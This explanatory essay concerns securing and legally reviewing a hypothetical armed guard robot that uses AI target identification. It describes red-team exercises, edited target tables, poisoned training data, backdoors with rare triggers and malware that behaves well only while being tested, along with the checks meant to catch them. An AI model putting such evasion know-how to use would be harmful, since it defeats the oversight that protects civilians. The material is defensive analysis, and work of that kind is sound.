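In the attack exercise, held on a closed range, outside testers may alter the identification software's table, threshold, or model, or the picture it shows on the operator's screen. Technicians first remove the ammunition and the bolt and connect the firing circuit to a lamp and a recorder, so that a successful attack lights the lamp instead of firing the weapon. Dummies on rails stand in for patients.

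The testers should start with access to the robot's main computer. Officials from American weapon programmes complained that testers had help no enemy would have, but this exercise is meant to show what a false identification can do after a break-in. If the testers spent the whole week trying to get past a password, the army would learn only how secure the password is. They should not have access to the interlock board at first, so that the army can see whether it still works when everything else has been compromised. Later they should try to gain access to the board as well.

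Part of the exercise should take place without warning the guards. American operators once failed to notice a test team for several weeks. The robot fails the test if its guards don't notice that it has begun requesting permission to shoot patients, even if the lamp stays dark. The file should also record who paid the testers and whether the manufacturer could edit their report.

If testers try 30 alterations and none lights the lamp, they cannot use that result to put an upper limit on the success rate of real attacks, as they could with 30 random trials, because the next attacker will look for an alteration they did not try.

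Few armies have people who can attack both AI models and computer networks. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build the American military a red team, a group of friendly attackers with the tools and skills to assess battlefield AI under operational conditions. The programme addresses a gap, since the Pentagon's testing office has been losing staff. Detailed findings on particular weapons will probably stay secret, though, so SABER may help the military's own reviewers more than outsiders.

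### What the lawyer has to decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. The treaty does not set a method or deadline for the review, require the state to publish the result, or appoint an outside body to check it.

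The review of an ordinary machine gun is short because the ammunition is lawful and a soldier decides whom to aim at, so distinguishing civilians from fighters is a matter of training and discipline. In the hospital robot, software written months earlier makes part of that decision. The lawyer reviewing the robot therefore has to check the evidence file for how often the software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, where it does so, and what happens next. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the parties to a conflict must also avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Accuracy scores do not measure either.

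Whether the lawyer should consider hacking is less clear. The protocol's drafters did not expect states to foresee every misuse of a weapon, since people can misuse almost any weapon, and a rifle does not become unlawful because a murderer might steal it. On this view, malware is the attacker's crime and falls outside the review. But the law also forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a military objective, and a robot may be such a weapon if the army can't tell which software it will be running next week. The second argument seems better where the weakness is known or easy to find, but it is less persuasive where an attacker would need years of work and a state's resources.

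### When a change makes a new weapon

Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon and does not mention updates. The Red Cross interprets it to include existing weapons modified in ways that alter their function. The Pentagon's directive explicitly requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further and treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Installing a new model in that software would then change the weapon even if the gun and mount stayed the same.

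A lawyer who judges a change by its function can learn very little from its size. Moving unarmed people out of "never engage" alters only one row, but it makes a guard robot dangerous to everyone on the road. A rewrite of the loudspeaker program may alter thousands of lines without affecting anyone's safety. The table gives one reasonable way to sort the changes, though lawyers could defend others.

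| Change to the hospital robot | Tests to repeat | Fresh legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| New loudspeaker program | Start-up and fail-safe checks | No |
| One more school on the no-strike list | A check that the robot holds fire there | No |
| Retrained model with the same classes | Errors on civilians, attack exercise | A short one; a full one if any group's error rate rises |
| Lower confidence threshold | Errors on civilians | Yes |
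| Unarmed people moved to "ask the operator" | All of them | Yes, and the army should expect a refusal |
| Same robot, moved to a checkpoint in a town | Errors on civilians there, firing arc | Yes |

A retrained model is the hardest case because its developers may be right that it does the same job slightly better on average, even if it has become worse at recognising people with stretchers. The tests on each group therefore have to come before the lawyer decides.

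Malware doesn't trigger any of these rules, because a review starts when somebody submits a change, and an attacker doesn't submit one. The approval should therefore list the file hashes of the release that the lawyer reviewed. Any file on the robot whose hash isn't listed then counts as unreviewed, and the start-up checks can keep the gun disarmed without anyone having to judge how important the difference is.

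### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012 and covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the January 2023 version the directive's first major update.

Both kinds of weapon need anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Testing must be realistic, assume an enemy who adapts, and include repeated cyber tests. Developers must also test changes made after the first operational tests to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Before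 fielding the weapon, the army must show that it can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming is also useful to an attacker, unless quick updates go through the same signature checks as slower ones.

The directive sets no numerical pass mark. Its standards are "appropriate", "sufficient" and "acceptable", and a senior research official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It adds that minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That is fair, since a gun that can't fire can't defend anyone. But a reviewer in the hospital gate example still needs to find a numerical threshold elsewhere.

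Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, along with the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. A changed version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, target sets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

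The hospital robot would not need that review. Its operator approves each target, so it is semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. If the army added such a mode, the robot would need the three officials' approval, because the exemption for supervised defensive guns covers only guns that fire at equipment, not people.

This is a sensible way to save senior officials' time, but it classifies weapons by how the army intends to use them. Malware that supplied false approvals would make the robot autonomous in practice, though nobody would have reviewed it as an autonomous weapon. The ordinary testing requirements therefore have to address this risk.

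It is hard to say how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official said he could not comment on individual systems. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or some passed it in secret. Human Rights Watch calls the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and campaigners want meaningful human control, which is a stronger safeguard.

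### An update that has not appeared

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. RTVI, a Russian-language outlet that relays The Washington Post, reported that no new version had come out by the end of September. None seems to have become public by early December either.

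The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and we don't know what a replacement would change. The lack of an announcement doesn't quite prove that the Pentagon has missed its deadline, because it revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. People also disagree about how much needs changing. Tan (2026) takes one side in a July article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

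The memorandum sets out what the new version must be consistent with. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". No company or adversary may have the ability to prevent the use of a military AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. For the hospital robot, this supports letting only the army hold the signing keys. It also rules out a manufacturer's private switch for halting a faulty fleet, so the army would have to operate the fleet-wide stop itself.

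The same sentence in the memorandum treats disabling a weapon as seriously as altering it. Read strictly, that counts against any safeguard that locks the gun when somebody damages a file, since an enemy could use the safeguard to disarm the robot. A new directive that followed this reading would make a fail-safe state harder to justify. A directive would serve civilians better if it distinguished between a gun that stops working and a gun that attacks the wrong people. That distinction is compatible with the memorandum, which also requires corrective action when a system behaves in unintended ways.

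The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems within 120 days, and a plan that includes a test range for national security AI. Both could help with the attack exercise, if weapon programmes can use them.

### Ten days for the lawyers

While the directive is pending, Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, has shortened reviews for counter-drone systems only, in a memo dated 28 September 2026. According to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's announcement, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". The memo does not change the rules on how troops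 use these weapons or authorise anyone to compromise safety.

This relief does not apply to the hospital robot, because it fires at people. The memo is still a useful test of how far an army can speed up its reviews.

The case for speed is strong, because waiting can kill people too. Suppose attackers strike the hospital once a year at random and the robot would save four lives each time. A 90-day review then costs

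4 × 90/365 ≈ 1 life

on average. If the robot has a fault that would kill 20 civilians, the review is worth the wait as long as it has a better than 5 per cent chance of finding it. A 10-day review costs about a tenth of a life and needs a chance of only about 0.5 per cent. So the short review is clearly better if it finds as much as the long one, and nearly worthless if it is a formality.

The memo counts the 10 days for legal review from the arrival of the necessary information. Nobody can run 90,000 trials in 10 days, but a lawyer can read a finished evidence file in that time, so a fast review can still use a full file. The danger is that somebody under pressure decides that less information is necessary.

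The rule against repeated safety reviews is reasonable for an unchanged weapon, because a second team that reruns the same tests learns little. For a changed weapon, the rule's effect depends on which changes count as "material". A clerk who judges by the number of changed lines would approve an edited row in a target table without a new review. A poisoned model is even less likely to be reviewed, because its developers see no new risk and so have no reason to ask for a review. An army could close much of this gap by treating every new software hash as a new configuration and running the quick tests on it automatically.

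Under the memo, a refusal also needs a signed explanation and goes to the department's counter-drone task force, ExecutiveGov reports. If an authority has not answered within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office. Approvers must draw on clearances and test results from other services, and issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected copy dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The other corrections mostly concern which legal office handles the reviews.

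Recording the harm caused by delay is fair, because reviewers otherwise see only the harm that approval might cause. But if reviewers who refuse a release must sign an explanation and have their names listed, while wrong approvals leave no comparable record, they will tend to approve. An army could balance this by requiring whoever approves a release to accept in writing the risk that the robot will fire at the wrong target.

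The trade is probably acceptable in many cases for counter-drone weapons, because the intended target is a machine and some of these systems jam drones instead of shooting at them. A gun that mistakes an ambulance helicopter for a drone would still kill people, and whatever it fires could hit people on the ground when it falls. The trade would be bad for robots that shoot at people, which may be the next weapons to face pressure for quick fielding. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027.

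### What states have agreed in Geneva

International rules on this subject are much less detailed than the American ones. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. Another makes risk assessment part of design, testing and deployment. The principles address the right problem, but they are not binding, and an army could satisfy the one on hacking with a brief review.

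A group of government experts has since worked on a fuller text. RTVI, again relaying The Washington Post and its unnamed sources, reports that American and Russian diplomats had several requirements removed on 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's session. The deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not comment. If the account is accurate, the draft lost the provisions that would have made an evidence file and a human check international expectations.

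The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ended early the next morning. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the decision itself creates no new restrictions.

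Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The idea seems to have broad support, since 163 states called for negotiating an instrument in a UN resolution in October. Ukraine supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, although it is testing such weapons in a war. But the convention decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the proposal.

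In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups that support a treaty warn that autonomous weapons will become entrenched in military practice over time. They also warn that these weapons risk unlawful killings and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate prohibitions on some systems and controls on others. The UN human rights office adds that, without a prohibition, armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people.

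The United States and Russia, the main opponents of a treaty, have long maintained that existing humanitarian law, which already applies to these weapons, is enough. Washington also worries about rivals, whom it accuses in the June memorandum of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A state that keeps a treaty while its enemy cheats may end up worse off. Cheating would be easy because an inspector can count missiles but can't see from outside whether a robot waits for its operator. This is a serious problem for any rule about software, but it is as much a reason to improve inspection as to reject a treaty.

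A treaty could impose duties on a robot's owner, though it would not deter an attacker who edits the target table, since that person is already breaking the law. Binding rules could turn the 2019 advice on hacking into a duty to test robots against it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the robots that may kill someone after a change to a single row of that table. The hospital robot would probably remain legal under such a ban because a person approves every shot, but its army would still have to show that the approval works.

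## Finding tampering in service and responding to it

The lawyer's approval covers the release she reviewed, but the hospital robot may stand at its gate for years. Technicians will open its case, updates will arrive on USB sticks, and an intruder who failed before the robot entered service can try again. The army therefore has to keep checking the robot for tampering, and the guards have to know what to do when it fails a check.

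### Four checks

The quickest check is attestation, in which the robot sends a signed report of which software it started. A mobile robot can send this report before each mission, and the hospital robot can send it at each shift change.

A self-test checks the robot's behaviour rather than its files. While the interlock keeps the firing circuit open, the commander's terminal feeds the robot 200 secret pictures of unarmed people and records how it would respond to each. The record must include requests to fire as well as labels, because an edited table leaves every label correct. The terminal should compare the answers with those the approved release gave to the same pictures at the depot. If it compared them with the correct answers instead, a healthy model that mislabels one unarmed person in 1,000 would raise an alarm on about 18 per cent of mornings. A frozen model should repeat its mistakes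 almost exactly, so any clear difference from the depot answers is suspicious.

If an alteration makes the robot mistreat a share f of unarmed people, the chance that n pictures reveal it is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 200 pictures, the chance of detection is 87 per cent if f is 1 per cent, but only 18 per cent if f is 0.1 per cent. Repeating the test for thirty mornings, with 200 new pictures each time, raises the second figure above 99 per cent.

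Malware that recognises the test can behave properly until the test ends, as Volkswagen's diesel software did during emissions tests. The army should therefore keep the test pictures off the robot, replace them often and show them at random times. Malware could also wait until the gun is live. The terminal can prevent this by setting the robot's software to "armed" while the interlock stays off, because the main computer cannot sense whether the gun has power.

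For the third check, the robot saves its pictures and labels, and a trusted computer elsewhere runs the same release on the same pictures. At 500 arrivals a day and one megabyte a picture, a day's record fits on a USB stick. This check covers real visitors, including kinds of people missing from the test pictures. The trusted computer could instead run an independently trained model, which might expose poisoned training data. But two models that each mislabel one unarmed person in 1,000 would disagree about once a day at every gate, and someone would have to review each case.

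Headquarters can also monitor the whole fleet for sudden changes in what the robots classify as hostile. A healthy hospital robot makes about 20 requests to fire a day, but one with an edited table would pass 40 within about two hours. If the alarm limit is 40 a day and visitors arrive independently, a fleet of 500 healthy robots would produce a false alarm about once every 11 weeks. Soldiers tend to arrive in groups, so the real limit would have to be higher. Guards can report the counts by telephone, so the robots don't need a network connection.

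A smaller fault could stay under the limit. A model that mislabels only people with stretchers, 2 per cent of unarmed arrivals, would add about 10 requests a day at each gate. At one gate that could look like a busy day, but across 500 gates the total would rise by almost half. If the fault was in the release from its first day, headquarters will see the rise only if it compares the new release with the old one. The army can send each release to ten gates for a week before the other gates get it. Over that week, the stretcher fault would add about 700 requests to the ten gates' usual 1,400.

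| Corruption | Attestation | Self-test | Trusted copy, same release | Fleet counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited table file | Reveals it | Reveals it | Misses it if it compares only labels | Reveal it within hours |
| Table changed in memory after start-up | Misses it | Reveals it unless the malware recognises the test | Misses it if it compares only labels | Reveal it within hours |
| Dormant malware in a stored file | Reveals it | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it until it acts |
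| Backdoor in the approved model | Misses it | Misses it unless a picture contains the trigger | Misses it | Miss it until the trigger appears |
| Deceptive object in front of the camera | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, because the copy makes the same mistake | Reveal it only if it affects many people |

A backdoor with a rare trigger can get past all four, so the army still needs the interlock and the operator however often it tests. In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, Akkus (2020) recommends that a weapon report interference to its operator, including how much the interference has reduced the weapon's reliability, and abort the mission if its targeting software has been compromised. Akkus also accepts that a sophisticated intruder might conceal the interference.

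### Inspecting 50 robots out of 500

Some checks need a technician, who can read the storage chips with separate equipment so that malware on the robot can't falsify the result. An army with 500 robots will be tempted to inspect a sample. Suppose an intruder has altered 5 of them and technicians pick 50 at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(450 × 449 × 448 × 447 × 446) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 0.59

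so they find at least one about 41 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance they would have to inspect about 225 robots, nearly half the fleet. If the intruder has altered only one robot, 50 inspections find it 10 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance takes 475.

Inspecting a fresh sample of 50 every month would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five within six months, but the altered robots could be in service all that time. At two hours each, 225 inspections take 450 hours, whereas a program can collect attestation reports from all 500 robots in a morning. This is a strong argument for checking every robot automatically. A few random inspections by hand are still worthwhile, because the automatic check relies on a security chip that may have a flaw. If inspectors find an altered robot, the army should inspect the rest.

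### The cost of false alarms

Suppose each robot in a fleet of 500 runs one automatic check a day, and a healthy robot fails one check in 1,000. The fleet then produces about 183 false alarms a year, or one every two days. If each false alarm keeps a robot's gun off for four hours, the fleet's guns are off because of false alarms less than 0.02 per cent of the time.

The larger problem is that crews might stop paying attention to the alarm. With one real case of tampering a year, they would see more than 180 false alarms for each true one, and the alarm could become as easy to ignore as the one on the American weapon, which was always red.

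An army can't stop all 500 robots every other day, so it needs a stricter rule for stopping the fleet than for stopping a single robot. Waiting for two alarms on the same day doesn't help much, because that would happen by chance on about 33 days a year, and three alarms would still coincide on about five. A better rule is to stop the fleet once a technician confirms that one robot's files differ from the approved copy, which the technician may be able to do within an hour.

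An enemy might also want to set off alarms so that the owner withdraws the system. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a study of the law on countermeasures against military AI, describes a strategy called random drop, in which the attacker lowers a system's accuracy without caring which errors follow. This is easier than causing a particular error, and it may be enough to prompt a withdrawal.

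### From the alarm to a return to service

Suppose the robot requests permission to shoot a man on a stretcher. The operator refuses and presses the stop button, which cuts the gun's power but leaves the computer running. Guards with their own weapons take over the gate.

They then warn people nearby with their own voices, because malware may control the loudspeaker, and send ambulances to another entrance. If the robot has already fired, they help the wounded before working on the machine.

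Once a technician confirms that the target table differs from the approved copy, two officers order every robot with the same software to stop. They should not wait to find the cause. But people may die because the robots are stopped. If 500 gates each face one attack a year, there are about 1.4 attacks a day. If a robot saves four lives in each attack, a day without the robots leads to between five and six more deaths on average, unless guards fill the gap. Robots out of contact won't receive the order. Vignard asks whether the owner of such a weapon could patch it remotely, recall it or at least put it into a fail-safe shutdown. For a robot that keeps radio silence, the army has to arrange this before launch, for example by setting a time after which the gun loses power.

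Next, the technician copies the working memory, which would be lost if the computer were switched off, and then the logs and the stored files. Two people record the hash of each copy so that any later change to the copy can be detected. Malware with full control of the computer could have edited the logs, so the interlock board should keep its own record of key turns, barrel angles, requests and shots. Investigators should also collect any unusual object on the road.

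The army can then restore the robot from a trusted build, preferably on a new main computer, because malware can survive in parts that an ordinary reinstallation doesn't overwrite. The army can keep the replaced computer as evidence.

Restoring the same signed model is the right response if somebody altered the robot after delivery, but it may bring the fault back if the attacker poisoned the training data, because the signed file itself contains the backdoor. The new copy will have the correct hash, pass attestation and misidentify the same people. Before restoring anything, investigators should run the approved release on a clean computer with the pictures from the incident. If it makes the same mistake, the army needs a retrained model or an older one that predates the bad data. The approved release may also contain the software flaw that let the intruder in.

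Investigators may need weeks to find the point of entry, which could be a maintenance laptop, a stolen signing key or an off-site contractor. Kwik notes that even the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for drones. Until investigators find the point of entry, the restored robot can watch the road with its gun unpowered.

Before arming the robot again, the army should have an explanation of the fault that lets engineers reproduce it, proof that outside testers can no longer get in the same way, and passing results from the tests of civilian protection, the interlock and the fail-safe state. Somebody other than the officer who needs the robot back should sign the decision. If nobody finds the cause, the cautious choice is to leave the gun off permanently. An army may find that hard to accept for 500 robots, and in wartime it might reasonably bring some of them back with a different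 model and a guard beside each.

### Error, tampering or excuse

When the network produces a false label, investigators can replay the recorded pictures through the approved release and see whether it makes the same decision. They can't simply read the cause in the network because, according to Vignard, the path from input to output is too convoluted to trace back.

| Cause | Files and memory on the robot | Approved release shown the same pictures | Other evidence |
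|---|---|---|---|
| Edited table or replaced model | A stored file differs | Protects the people | Access logs, maintenance visits |
| Malware only in memory | Stored files match; memory differs | Protects the people | None, perhaps, if somebody switched the computer off |
| Poisoned training data | Everything matches | Repeats the mistake | The victims share a feature; the bad samples share a source |
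| Recognition error | Everything matches | Repeats the mistake | Bad light, odd angles, rare objects |
| Deceived camera | Everything matches | Repeats the mistake | A strange object or signal at the scene |
| The owner's own order | Everything matches what the owner signed | Repeats the decision | Orders, messages, signing records |

The replay separates changes made on the robot from faults in the approved release, but telling the other causes apart takes more work. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled "rifle" with about 90 per cent certainty, even when they turned it round. An investigator with only the software would find an unexplained error, but one who had also kept the turtle could repeat the test without it to see whether the error disappeared.

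To separate poisoning from ordinary error, investigators can look for what the victims had in common. Suppose the robot asked to shoot eight unarmed people, and seven of them carried a blue bag of a kind that one visitor in 20 carries. The probability of at least seven by chance is

8 × 0.05^7 × 0.95 + 0.05^8 ≈ 0.000000006

or six in a billion, so the bag almost certainly matters. But the model might have learned this shortcut from innocent pictures of soldiers with blue bags. The training record can show whether the misleading pictures came from one supplier and whether their labels were false. Even then, a careless annotator and a malicious one may leave the same trace.

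An owner who ordered an attack might blame hackers, and could plant malware on the robot afterwards to support the story. Depositing the hashes of each release and the daily attestation reports with a neutral body would help guard against this. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the software, but the owner couldn't rewrite them after a shooting. If the last report before the deaths shows an unaltered table and the owner produces an altered one, the owner has to explain how and when the table changed. The owner's conduct is also evidence, since an army that believed its robots were compromised would probably have stopped the others.

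### Who is responsible for the deaths

Suppose investigators find that an enemy hacker moved unarmed people out of "never engage", and that the robot killed three patients after a tired operator approved its requests.

The law defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Editing a table is not violent in itself, but Kwik explains that lawyers increasingly look at an act's effects. There is little dispute that a hacker who takes full control of a weapon and kills with it becomes the attacker and has to obey the rules that protect civilians. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement by legal experts that does not bind states, extends this to someone who only interferes with a weapon but chooses what kind of target it strikes. The hacker at the hospital did that, and if he meant the robot to kill civilians, he may have committed a war crime.

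The experts disagree about a hacker's obligations when he interferes with a robot without choosing a target. He might, for example, lower the confidence threshold only to make the robot unreliable, knowing that unarmed people might die. According to Kwik, the *Oslo Manual* suggests that this hacker may have broken the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, while the army keeps the attacker's obligations. Kwik would place those obligations on the hacker too if the hacker could reasonably foresee the harm, because even a careful army may be unable to detect the interference in time.

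In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, compares such cases with deflecting a missile. He thinks it may be hard to call the deflection an attack if nobody picks a new target, since the violence still comes from the state that fired the missile. He adds that many cases between deflection and full control remain unsettled. Kwik's view seems better for a guard robot, because the missile was already on its way to kill someone, whereas the robot would probably have left the patients alone if the hacker had not interfered.

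Kwik also considers poisoned training data less likely to count as an attack, because months may pass before any harm occurs and the owner decides where to use the robot. A backdoor is more likely to count, because the attacker largely controls when it acts. This distinction matters mainly when the attacker did not set out to harm civilians, since Kwik treats any deliberate attempt to harm them as an attack.

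A hacker who belongs to a state's forces or acts under its direction can still face trial, though the state is also responsible. On 3 December 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The American Society of International Law describes it as the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to the effect of new technologies on its work. The policy confirms that the court's founding treaty applies to conduct in cyberspace, but it does not expand the court's jurisdiction, according to CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* points out that states have discussed international law in cyberspace for more than twenty years but have largely overlooked criminal law.

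The army that owns the robot has its own duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a legal analysis of hacked missiles, argues that these precautions could include protecting a weapon against intrusion, but concedes that no explicit state practice yet supports this reading. Akkus adds that once an army can feasibly detect interference, the same duty may require it to acquire the means to do so. Kwik thinks the owner must keep monitoring its systems even when the hacker counts as the attacker, but only for interference that it could foresee and identify. On these views, an army that skipped attestation for months would be in a much weaker legal position than one that ran every check but missed a well-hidden backdoor.

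In Kwik's view, commanders may rely on a favourable weapons review but must stay alert to signs that the weapon is compromised. A guard commander who heard about repeated requests to shoot patients and kept the gun armed could be responsible for that decision. The operator's honest mistake would not normally be a war crime. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. It fits badly here because neither a robot nor an enemy hacker is a subordinate in the ordinary sense. Akkus examines proposals to extend the rule to autonomous weapons, or to split responsibility among several people, and rejects them as impracticable.

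Manufacturers are harder to hold liable. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, so victims would usually have to sue in national courts. American courts largely shield a military contractor from liability if the government approved the design, the product matched it and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A manufacturer that hid a known flaw in its update program would have much less protection.

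All of this depends on proving who did what. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack, and tampering adds another person to identify. Kwik and Boothby both acknowledge that intent is even harder to prove. In one Cyber Law Toolkit scenario, two states struggle for control of a missile that hits a neighbourhood, and an independent inquiry can't determine who controlled it at the last moment. The *Oslo Manual* accepts that it may then be impossible to assign responsibility to either side. In another of the Toolkit's scenarios, a state redirects an incoming missile within its own territory so it can accuse the enemy of a war crime, killing its own civilians. The Toolkit treats this as a violation of their right to life but not as an "attack", because the state directed no violence at its adversary.

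Akkus concludes that operators must be able to prove when they lost control of a weapon. If the hospital's guards switch off the main computer after the shooting, they may erase the only evidence that an intruder changed the table.
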